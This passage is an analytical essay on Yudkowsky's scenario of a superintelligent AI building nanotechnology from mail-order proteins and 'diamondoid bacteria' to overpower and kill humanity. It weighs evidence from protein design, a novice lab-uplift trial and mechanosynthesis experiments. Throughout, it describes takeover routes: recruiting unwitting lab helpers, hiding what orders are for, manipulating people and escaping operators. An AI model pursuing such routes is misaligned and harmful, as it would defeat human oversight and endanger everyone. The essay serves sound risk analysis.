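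He reasons the same way about the route a superintelligence would take. An intruder can sometimes take complete control of a computer by combining several minor flaws, and he expects a superintelligence to combine its abilities in the same way. "If one path is blocked, you choose another", he writes.

How much this helps the AI depends on the obstacle. If one laboratory refuses an order, the AI can try another, and if one person gets suspicious, there are billions of other people. But if protein machines cannot build hard materials, every route that uses protein machines fails, however many suppliers and helpers the AI has found. The first three steps have obvious substitutes, but it is much harder to name any for the last two.

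### The objection from protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A DNA sequence determines the order of the amino acids, and a laboratory can copy that sequence. Someone who wants a new molecular tool therefore has to know which sequence will produce the right shape.

For decades this looked close to hopeless, and Foresight Institute's *atomically precise protein folding software aids nanotechnology* describes the problem's reputation for "horrific difficulty". A standard textbook calculation shows why. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could sit in only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a trillion trillion shapes every second would take more than ten million billion years to check them all.

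Yudkowsky says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was incredibly unlikely to solve the problem. He recalled this in a comment on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post that argues against his scenario. Another commenter remembered the same scepticism but had trouble finding good examples of it. The calculation never justified such a strong conclusion. Many real proteins fold in well under a second, so they clearly don't try every shape, and a program that predicts the result doesn't have to either.

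In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out, and from the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold 2 is not a superintelligence, but it did most of what the sceptics had thought a superintelligence couldn't do.

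Yudkowsky concludes that the kind of reasoning now used to rule out nanotechnology would have ruled out AlphaFold 2 in 2008. He had also thought that predicting structures was the hardest or least likely step on the pathway, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they fold predictably. That weaker claim goes back to Drexler (1981), who proposed in *Protein design as a pathway to molecular manufacturing* that designing a protein to fold in a planned way is much easier than predicting how a natural one folds. An engineer can discard any sequence whose behaviour is hard to predict, while a biologist has to work with the proteins that exist.

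The sceptics were wrong about protein folding, and anyone who now calls a problem incomputable because the obvious method is slow should be less sure. But AlphaFold 2 learned from half a century of laboratory work, and no comparable collection of measurements exists for machines that nobody has made. Its success is evidence that an AI can get far more out of a large body of data than people expected, but not that an AI can do without one.

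### What AlphaFold 2 left open

One reply to Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, especially in long loops, and marks parts of its predictions as low-confidence. The reply also objected that nobody was close to predicting how proteins fold when they interact. That objection is now out of date, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other, DNA and smaller molecules, though not always correctly.

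A larger gap is that the chapter's Step 1 requires proteins that "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction", and knowing a protein's shape is only part of meeting that requirement. A protein used as a tool has to grip the right molecule and then release it. A protein machine has to move through a series of shapes in order, whereas AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single static structure. If the machine has many parts, they also have to assemble correctly in a crowded liquid. Before these advances, Foresight Institute wrote in a post that people could already make nearly any protein they liked, but didn't know how to design ones that would do what they needed.

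Researchers have made progress in designing proteins. Years before AlphaFold 2, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington was making proteins with shapes unlike any in nature, as Foresight Institute's *de novo protein design space extends far beyond biology* reported. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. In 2025 his laboratory used AI to design enzymes that break a particular kind of chemical bond, and the finished molecules closely matched the designs. Such enzymes are harder to design than new shapes because they have to hold their target correctly through several stages of a reaction.

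These results make step 1 much more believable than it was in 2008, since an AI well short of superintelligence can now design some working proteins. Step 4 requires a set of proteins that reads instructions and builds whatever they specify. Living cells have such a builder, the ribosome, which makes proteins, but nobody has designed one from scratch.

### The loudspeaker and the last step

The idea of sending instructions by loudspeaker shows how much the chapter leaves to be worked out. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. At 20,000 vibrations per second, the highest pitch people can hear, the wavelength is

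1,500 / 20,000 = 0.075 metres,

or 7.5 centimetres. That is more than ten million times the width of a typical protein. A loudspeaker therefore couldn't tell one machine to do one thing and its neighbour to do another. It could send every machine in the beaker the same signal, which might be enough if they were all identical and all doing the same work, since a detector can be far smaller than the wave it detects. But each machine would need a part that senses the vibration and another that turns a pattern of vibrations into a sequence of operations, and the chapter doesn't describe either. Yudkowsky did write "perhaps" before mentioning the loudspeaker, and an AI might prefer to send chemical or light signals. It would still need machines that could read them.

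Step 5 covers everything between a protein in water and Drexler's factories in a single sentence. It may need three generations of machines or three hundred. Each generation would have to make parts that the previous one could not make directly, and nobody knows what most of those parts would be. Yudkowsky restated the scenario in 2022 with bacteria made of diamond-like material as the product, and chemists' doubts about that version mostly concern this last step.

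### The person with the vials

Step 3 is easier to test, because it needs only people, a laboratory and an AI that can give advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

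The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and taught participants safety but not biology. They told participants what to produce, but participants had to work out how, including which materials to choose from a list that contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

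Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though chance could plausibly explain that too (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.025). People with chatbots also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

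This is weak evidence that the chatbots made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the main measure, but hardly anyone succeeded in either group. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the chatbots reduced that chance, to 2.6.

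The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants grew less impressed with the chatbots over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. A better AI would make fewer mistakes about sequences, but it would not automatically improve anyone's manual skill or powers of observation. Manual skill may matter less than people suppose, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, which was better than the researchers had expected.

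A superintelligence could direct its helper toward its own goal, whereas the 2025 chatbots in the trial depended on beginners to ask the right questions. It could also pay an experienced technician instead of relying on a novice. It would need only one helper to succeed, whereas the trial measured how often people succeed on average. The trial was easier than the scenario in some ways, because the researchers provided the building, equipment and materials and paid people to turn up. But the help that mid-2025 chatbots gave isn't an upper limit on the help a better AI would give, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

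The trial shows only that, in 2025, AIs that outperformed experts on written biology tests added little to what beginners achieved in the lab. Anyone who argues that step 3 would be easy because an AI has high test scores has to explain why a future AI's scores would translate into success in the lab.

### How many experiments?

The figure of a week depends mostly on how often the AI has to stop and wait for a result. Let W be the thinking the project needs, in years at human speed, s the factor by which the AI outpaces a human thinker, n the number of experiments that have to happen one after another, and L the time each takes. Then, roughly,

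total time = W/s + nL.

At a millionfold speed, ten thousand years of thinking takes less than four days. If each order to a laboratory takes three days, the rest of the week allows one order. Even if the thinking took no time, the week would allow only two. A hundred orders in a row would take 300 days, however fast the AI was.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, as reported in *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In this formula, extra speed stops helping once nL makes up most of the total. Extra intelligence could still help by reducing n, which is what the two sides disagree about.

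Only experiments that depend on earlier results add to n, so thousands of tests run in parallel count as one round. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside cells. The system cut the cost by 40%, using more than 36,000 reactions but only six rounds. People still had to handle the chemicals. Such automation shortens L and removes some of the need for a human accomplice. But GPT-5 took six rounds to improve a known process, which doesn't suggest that an AI of its level could invent a new one in two.

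*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues for a large n. An AI may learn from much less data than people do, but it can't learn from none, and nobody has data on how these particular machines would behave. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly tested the specifications of its chips. The parts of a nanomachine have no such tested specifications. The author accepts that physicists already know the relevant laws, but points out that applying them exactly to a large system is far beyond any computer, so engineers use approximations and check them by experiment. A commenter adds that an AI that has just escaped onto the internet might need enormous computing power to design nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that much computing power.

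Some sceptics go further and suspect that the existing scientific record doesn't contain the necessary information. The Foresight Institute imagined an alien stranded on Earth with all its civilisation's knowledge on a thumb drive, who could build nanotechnology by ordering the right proteins. The alien has an easier task than the AI because its civilisation has already done the necessary experiments.

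Probability theory makes the sceptics' point precise. Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, make different predictions about whether a molecular part will work, and D is everything people have ever measured. Then

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If the existing data are equally likely under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is 1. The data then don't favor either hypothesis, and more thinking about them won't change that.

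The same equation also supports the other side. A hundred independent pieces of evidence, each favouring H₁ by only 1.1 to 1, together favour it by more than 13,000 to 1. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argues that a careful enough mind could likewise combine faint and noisy evidence into near-certainty. On this view, people need constant feedback from experiments because they reason so badly, and a mind that made fewer errors could get much further between tests. This argument works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, because a hundred measurements that share one faulty assumption provide little more evidence than one.

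The physical laws are also known here, which weakens the claim that the information is missing. A molecular machine's behaviour follows from quantum mechanics, so in most cases people lack only the computation to predict it. Another commenter notes that chemists have approximate methods that are fairly accurate, take a tiny fraction of the computation an exact calculation needs, and keep improving. An AI might need the most demanding calculations only for the machine's basic parts. Engineers already design chips this way, simulating a single transistor in detail and then treating it as a simple component. The AI could also check its methods against measurements already online.

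The AI also has some freedom in what it builds, so it can avoid designs that depend on details it can't predict, as Drexler recommended for proteins, and it can include spares. Suppose a machine has 50 essential parts, each with a 90% chance of working as designed. The chance that all of them work is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, which is the compounding of errors that one of the sceptics describes. If the machine has three different versions of every part and needs only one of each to work, the chance rises to about 95%. As with Freitas's tenfold redundancy, the gain disappears if all three versions fail for the same reason. The machine also has to keep working with the failed versions still in it, which would be hard to achieve on a first attempt.

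Neither side has a way to calculate n. The sceptics seem right that it is unlikely to be one or two, because nobody has attempted several of the pathway's stages, and an approximation that works for familiar molecules may fail without warning on unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky's side seems right that human research is a poor guide to n, since people run many experiments that a better theorist could have skipped. The likely need for more than two rounds makes a one-week timeline very hard to defend, but it doesn't make the scenario safe, since fifty rounds at three days each would take five months.

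A longer project, however, would need laboratories to cooperate for months without anyone working out what the orders were for, while the AI still depended on people for its electricity. According to the forum post, operators who wanted to could delay an AI's nanotechnology by years, with minimal cooperation from the rest of the world. Its author expects this to become less true as factories and laboratories automate, which is already happening.

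### Two meanings of "conservative"

Near the end of the scenario, Yudkowsky writes that "absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption" for anyone designing a safe AI. He argues that if an AI would hurt people once it had magical powers, its design is wrong, and the designer should discover this on paper. The assumption is a way to test a design, though a quick reader could mistake it for a cautious estimate of the power an AI would have.

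Yudkowsky (2001) had separated the two ideas years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by comparing them to two questions about a toll bridge. To be conservative, someone estimating the bridge's income should assume that half as many people will cross as expected, while someone deciding how strong to make it should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

He then lists pairs of assumptions about AI that differ in the same way. A conservative forecaster would assume that an AI improves slowly, that people can always shut it down, and that it has to cooperate with them to survive. A conservative designer would assume that it improves within weeks or hours, that the first version has to be right, and that it has its own nanotechnology. An AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology can probably be trusted with traffic lights, just as a bridge that can carry tanks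 can also carry a minivan.

Let a be the power that a real AI will have, and A the power of an AI with nanotechnology. A designer who makes a system safe at every level of power up to A has succeeded if a ≤ A. The designer is using nanotechnology as an *upper* bound on the AI's power, and setting that bound too high only wastes effort. The takeover argument uses nanotechnology as a *lower* bound. It needs a ≥ A, so it fails if the bound is too high. The designer assumes nanotechnology because it is better to overestimate the AI than to underestimate it, but that reason is no evidence for the takeover argument. Civil engineers are careful with lower bounds. In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) notes that an engineer may claim only that a bridge will hold *at least* 30 tons, and that proving even this vaguer statement can take much of the theory that an exact figure would.

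Even for a designer, assuming the most powerful AI isn't always cautious. Yudkowsky concedes that overly conservative assumptions can make the problem impossible. They can also change people's plans. Some writers expect that any superintelligence could build nanotechnology quickly, and have suggested that the first one should use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The forum post's author objects that this plan would take one of the most dangerous steps first, since the builders might give a barely tested system whatever physical help it asked for. If nanotechnology would take years, people could use that time to study AIs that still depended on humans, but a safety plan that assumes absolute power from the first day leaves out that opportunity.

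Yudkowsky's chapter gives three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by any amount: the assumption is conservative, it discourages people from building AIs they don't understand, and he thinks such jumps are probable. Only the third is a reason to believe that the jumps will happen. A critic at Econlib (2016) made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's later statement that there is a "possibility" of AIs gaining ability very rapidly. The critic replied that, taken literally, this is true in every scenario, and that Yudkowsky should have given an unconditional probability with a time frame. In 2008 Yudkowsky had declined to give narrow confidence intervals on the subject, which is reasonable given how little anyone knew, but he didn't give wide ones either.

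## Diamondoid bacteria: the 2022 scenario and the dispute over it

In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the mail-order scenario a deadlier ending. Much of the later argument about AI and nanotechnology has been about this version, particularly the phrase "diamondoid bacteria".

### The claim and the example

The scenario comes from "AGI Ruin", the list of 43 dangers that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI. Item 2 opens by claiming, without naming a technology the AI would use, that a sufficiently intelligent AI with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", such as an internet connection, would not find it difficult to gain overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure.

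Yudkowsky then explains that he usually uses nanotechnology as his example because there is detailed analysis of the "physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do. The story begins as it did in 2008, with mail-order proteins that form a first nanofactory, but this factory now builds diamondoid bacteria. They run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might combine into tiny rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. Then they get into people's bloodstreams, hide, and strike on a timer. He writes that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

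One working route is enough to support the general claim, so the claim could still be true if diamondoid bacteria turned out to be impossible. Item 3 of the list mentions other routes. An AI might hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or it might be so good at manipulating people that any two-way contact with them is enough. But nanotechnology is the only route for which Yudkowsky appeals to detailed analysis, so much of the evidence he offers for the general claim depends on the diamondoid example.

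The word "attainable" is also stronger than the analysis supports. Drexler and Freitas calculated how finished machines would perform, which is little evidence about whether an AI could develop them. And diamondoid bacteria are free-roaming replicators, which Drexler was less certain about.

### A plan to sell nanofactories by 2030

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, tried to find out what diamondoid bacteria were. The phrase seems to be Yudkowsky's own. A search of the scientific literature produced no matches, and the earliest use titotal could find was a tweet from September 2021. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of molecules made of small carbon cages, the simplest of which is adamantane, while advocates of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds, including carbon nanotubes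 and sapphire. People had spent years trying to work with diamond in this way, so the lack of matches for Yudkowsky's phrase doesn't show that he made up the science too.

Freitas and Merkle led that effort, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures under computer control, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to have everything but the factory by 2023 and to be selling nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational, and the work had gradually stopped in the early 2010s.

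titotal worked through one of those papers, which simulates about the simplest job such a machine could have: carrying a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaving it there. A tool this small can't grip its load, so it has to form a chemical bond with it. titotal compares this to a bricklayer who glues his hand to a brick, glues the brick to the wall, and then rips his hand away.

In the simulation, the carbon bonds to the diamond readily, releasing about 3 electronvolts (eV) of energy. Removing the tool and leaving the carbon behind takes about 5 eV, which a machine could supply by pulling. But the carbon may come away with the tool, which takes less energy. The transfer failed in four out of five simulated attempts with a germanium tip and in every attempt with a silicon tip. Two tools would also fuse if their tips met, and a tip that touched another tool's surface would tear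 off hydrogen and become useless.

A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation left the carbon in place every time. titotal found this odd because the atoms always ended up in the arrangement with more energy. A commenter suggested that, since energy is force times distance, a stiff surface might hold the carbon with more force than the tool does, even if breaking the bond to the tool takes more energy in total. Neither could settle the matter without an experiment.

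### Ten months with diamond

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist whom GiveWell later interviewed, led the only experimental group that joined the project. In a 2004 debate he had called even this basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible", but he approved of the attempt to test it.

Moriarty told titotal that his group began working on diamond in 2008 and, in ten months, got a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Silicon is much easier to work with. Experimenters can clean it by passing a current through it until it reaches about 1,200°C, and they can repair a damaged microscope tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. They had much more success after changing to silicon, where they used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

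titotal concluded from this that apparently only one group had ever imaged diamond well enough, and that nobody else could tell whether they had put carbon in the right place. Moriarty had made the weaker claim that one paper was the *first* to show individual atoms on diamond with the kind of microscope the project needed. Still, a theorist designing tools would have had little reason to expect that cleaning the tip would stop the project. An AI designing a factory from published calculations would face many such surprises, though it could read Moriarty's account of this one.

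One reader replied that Drexler had chosen diamond mainly as a difficult test case, and that a real factory might use something easier. This is a good reason not to treat Moriarty's ten months as strong evidence against nanofactories in general. Those months are much better evidence of how far the research had progressed, and in 2023 Moriarty thought we were still "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario.

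### Why an AI couldn't simply calculate the answer

titotal doesn't expect better theory to make experiments unnecessary, because accurate quantum calculations quickly become expensive as molecules grow. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each one depends on the positions of all the others. Suppose a program uses a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction. One electron then has 10³, or 1,000, possible positions, and the program stores a number for each. For two electrons it needs a number for every *pair* of positions, which makes a million. For the ten electrons in a single water molecule it needs 10³⁰, far more than any computer can store.

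Chemists therefore use approximations. Their cost typically grows as

cost ∝ nᵏ,

where n measures the size of the system, such as the number of electrons. For density functional theory (DFT), the most popular method, k is about 3. For a standard high-accuracy method it is 7. Suppose, generously, that both methods take an hour on the same small molecule:

| Size of molecule | Time if k = 3 | Time if k = 7 |
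|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 times larger | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 10 times larger | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 100 times larger | 114 years | 11 billion years |

The size of the molecule a program can handle grows much more slowly than computing power. With a computer a million times faster, the quicker method could handle a molecule 100 times larger in the same time, but the accurate one could manage only about seven times larger. Simulating motion takes even more computation, because the program has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Following a molecule for a thousandth of a second therefore takes about a trillion steps.

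A commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company thinks the simulation methods that are practical to run aren't accurate enough for mechanosynthesis. Their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide which bond breaks. The commenter finds it very hard to get laboratory results to match simulations that took days or weeks, and reports that some of the reactions Merkle and Freitas simulated went differently when they had the money to try them. On this view, building the technology will take years of laboratory work, whether a person or a machine does it.

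This person has practical experience and, if anything, a commercial reason to sound optimistic. But they exaggerate in places. They claim that nobody writes programs for n⁷ methods and that helium is the largest thing anyone could simulate with one, but chemists routinely use such programs on molecules of a dozen atoms. They also say that DFT ignores the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules. Basic versions miss most of this effect, but many current ones correct for it.

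The same commenter is more hopeful about the design of finished parts. If a part is large, stiff and slow enough that it won't break any bonds, engineers can simulate it with a method whose computing time grows only as n², and AI could greatly speed up that work. The obstacle is the chemistry of putting the parts together.

A defender of Yudkowsky's scenario objected that the difficulty of computing an exact answer proves very little. Finding a protein's best fold is also intractable in the worst case, yet AlphaFold 2 provides a useful shortcut. The company owner accepted that an AI might find a shortcut here too, but said it would need new measurements to check the shortcut against.

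### Carbon on silicon

Some of those measurements now exist. Since December 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has reported a series of mechanosynthesis experiments, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors.

The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. Experimenters have moved single atoms with such tips for more than three decades, but they seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so they can't easily repeat a chemical reaction with it. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement by using a broad, flat probe and scattering tall molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe from underneath and can also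 react with it.

The molecule has three legs and a body based on adamantane, so it is a diamondoid in roughly the chemists' sense. A pair of carbon atoms sits on a germanium atom at the top, with an iodine cap that the experimenters remove to use the molecule as a tool. The team lined up an uncapped tool with one hydrogen atom on the silicon probe, switched off the voltage, brought the two together and pulled them apart. The tool removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

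By May 2026 the company could add atoms as well. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, then brought a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms up to the gap. The pair landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They made an X out of nine pairs, and made chains of four carbon atoms by attaching new pairs to ones already on the surface. Success rates for the different steps ranged from 84% to 97%.

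In 2023 titotal wrote that depositing one pair of carbon atoms "turned out to be too hard". That claim is now out of date for silicon, although none of these experiments used diamond. Moriarty said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. The four-carbon chains arguably meet that description, but barely.

The results also test the complaint about simulations. For the carbon to stay on the silicon, its bond to the tool's germanium has to break before its bond to the silicon does. When Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of similar bonds in small molecules, they got 5.200 eV for germanium and 5.139 eV for silicon. By those figures, the carbon should have tended to leave with the tool, but it nearly always stayed. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it is within about 0.04 eV, and DFT often does worse, so a difference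 of 0.06 eV is too small to rely on. A simulation of the whole movement did produce the right outcome, but the team published it together with the experiment, so it isn't clear that anyone would have trusted it beforehand.

In June, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could aim for particular arrangements only if they took about five steps or fewer. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon. They expected the new bond, at 5.488 eV, to keep the carbon pair attached to the tool, so that it would remove silicon more reliably. The redesigned tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

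This time the calculated bond was about 0.3 eV stronger than the carbon's bond to silicon, and the prediction was right. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, because a designer who can't calculate small differences can look for designs in which the differences are large, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding such designs.

The structures are still tiny. Building a part with 100,000 atoms, about the size of one of Freitas's pump rotors, would take 50,000 steps at two atoms per step. An even chance of making no mistakes would require a failure rate of about one in 72,000 per step. The failure rate for placing a carbon pair on its own was about one in 15, and even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. A machine that could correct its mistakes could work with a higher failure rate, and Blue and colleagues did remove stray silicon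 atoms.

Speed is another problem. The carbon experiments were done in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, and each tool delivered one pair of atoms. Cowie and colleagues give success rates based on 351 attempts. One of Drexler's devices, at a million operations a second, would make that many in less than a thousandth of a second.

### How long it might take

In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD who had studied nanotechnology as a possible catastrophic risk, published estimates for any nanotechnology, diamond-based or not, that could make a wide range of high-performance products quickly and cheaply. He thought there was a 20–70% chance that such technology was possible. If it was, his median guess for its arrival was 2110.

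For arrival by 2040 he gave a probability of 4–5%. He put 1–2% on nanotechnology coming before transformative AI, by which he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For nanotechnology coming after such AI, he multiplied three guesses:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

The 0.16 is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the 0.5 is the chance that the nanotechnology is possible, and the 0.4 is the chance that it would be developed by 2040 if both were true. He called his overall figure "very made up and not stable". The first guess is the easiest to update. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 would get 12% from the same calculation. They should perhaps also raise the 0.4 if they expect AI to arrive early enough to leave more time for the research.

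Snodin expected a long period of development with obvious warning signs. He thought most of the well-directed money was going into scanning-probe work at two companies, one of them the Canadian Bank Note Company, which funds the Ottawa experiments. He didn't consider this the most promising approach, but he wrote that surprisingly quick progress with scanning probes was perhaps the most likely way for the problem to turn out easier than it looked. The recent results are a small step in that direction.

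titotal guessed at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, "if it happens at all", and noted that enthusiasts have a poor record. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

titotal expects AI to make some simulations faster and to automate some of the work with microscopes. But an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret would have to work at human pace if it relied on people in a laboratory. To do without them, it would first need a highly automated laboratory, and building one would itself require people and probably take more than a few years. titotal concludes that secretly building nanotechnology would be a poor plan for an AI that wanted to destroy humanity, and that people who looked would have a very good chance of catching it.

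### Which AI?

titotal limited the main analysis behind that judgement to the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, meaning no rapid run of AIs building ever better AIs. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about AIs far more capable than people.

One critic therefore complained that titotal's evidence had almost nothing to do with the disagreement, because it showed that people had found mechanosynthesis hard, and the question was whether a superintelligence would. titotal answered that the post was meant to investigate one proposed method, not to refute AI risk as a whole. Another reader asked the critic what could count as evidence against the method if physical difficulties didn't.

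Both sides have a point. The history of diamond research bears on premise 1, that the technology can be built, and on how far people are from building it. It is only indirect evidence about premise 3, that a superintelligence could reach it. But Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to persuade people who doubted that intelligence would be enough for premise 3. A defender who replies that a superintelligence would find a way is repeating the claim they doubted, and they can fairly ask for another reason to accept it. Neither side said much about premise 2, and working diamondoid bacteria would plainly be lethal.

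Another commenter tried to supply a reason by asking whether a million superintelligences could invent nanofactories within a few years. He thought it about 80% likely that a diamondoid nanofactory was possible in principle, and 95% likely if it could use any material. He and titotal accepted that if such a machine was possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences would build it within a million years. They disagreed about how far the scale and time could be reduced toward one planet and a few years.

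The commenter suggested spreading one's uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. As an illustration, he gave a 5% chance that the first tenfold increase in research would be enough, then 5% of the remaining probability to the next tenfold increase, and so on. After k such increases, the chance of success is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

With a million times as much research (k = 6), this comes to 26%. The commenter's own guess for the million superintelligences was about 50%, which on these numbers would require 14 tenfold increases. If each increase had a 10% chance, seven would be enough. The method makes the disagreement clearer, but the answer depends almost entirely on the chance assigned to each tenfold increase, which nobody knows.

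He also compared titotal to someone in 1600 dismissing cars and flying machines. titotal replied that someone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. The commenter answered that progress has sped up since then. The world economy took about 600 years to double in 1600 and takes about 20 now, so a hundred years of progress then might correspond to about three today. He is right to warn against assuming that research will continue at its present speed, but economic growth is a very rough measure of how fast one difficult technology will advance.

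The commenter, however, wasn't assuming secrecy, and at one point he gave the superintelligences "an obedient human nation of servants". An AI that already commands a nation has much of the power that nanotechnology was meant to provide. As titotal pointed out, if an AI can invent nanotechnology only after defeating humanity, that invention is not evidence about whether it could defeat humanity.

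### "Covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build a diamond lattice by mechanosynthesis.

titotal thought the new phrase was worse. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons, and such bonds hold together the atoms of nearly every organic molecule. Ordinary bacteria are full of them, so the phrase doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's machines from living things, and nobody could use it to look up the research he had in mind. titotal also objected to his definition of "diamondoid" as tightly bonded carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, since chemists reserve the word for adamantane and its relatives. That correction contained a slip of its own. titotal said that these molecules aren't tetrahedral, but their carbon atoms have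 the same tetrahedral arrangement as those in diamond.

Yudkowsky probably meant machines with covalent bonds where living things rely on weaker forces. A protein's chain is covalent, for example, but it stays folded mostly through weaker attractions. titotal guessed at this meaning too, and replied that weak forces are often useful for building. A machine that assembles things has to release them, and the carbon-placing tool shows how hard this is when a strong bond holds the load.

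The broader phrase does make premise 1 easier to accept. The commenter who mentioned a million superintelligences guessed a 50% chance of seeing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal gave the diamondoid version a 0 to 10% chance, but was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible.

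But Drexler's calculations are mostly about stiff, diamond-like machines. Another reader observed that their stiffness should allow them to put every atom in the right place every time. Softer machines would work more like cells, with parts that drift into position, steps that often fail, and a repair system. We can't assume they would match Drexler's speeds or copy themselves as fast as Freitas's replicators. Yudkowsky's wider definition covers a technology that is more likely to be buildable, but he can no longer rely on those calculations to show how powerful it would be.

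## Living cells as proof of what small machines can do

Yudkowsky and Soares use algae to answer readers who find tiny self-copying factories implausible, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Algae exist, so nobody needs a calculation to show that they are possible. They can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across, and they run on sunlight and make more of themselves from air, water and dissolved minerals. Their ribosomes read instructions and build proteins.

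The argument from living cells is an existence proof, meaning it shows that something is possible by pointing to an existing case. Unlike the argument from diamondoid replicators, it doesn't depend on calculations about machines nobody has made. But it proves only that machines like algae can exist, and a takeover would need machines that do much more.

### Factories that copy themselves

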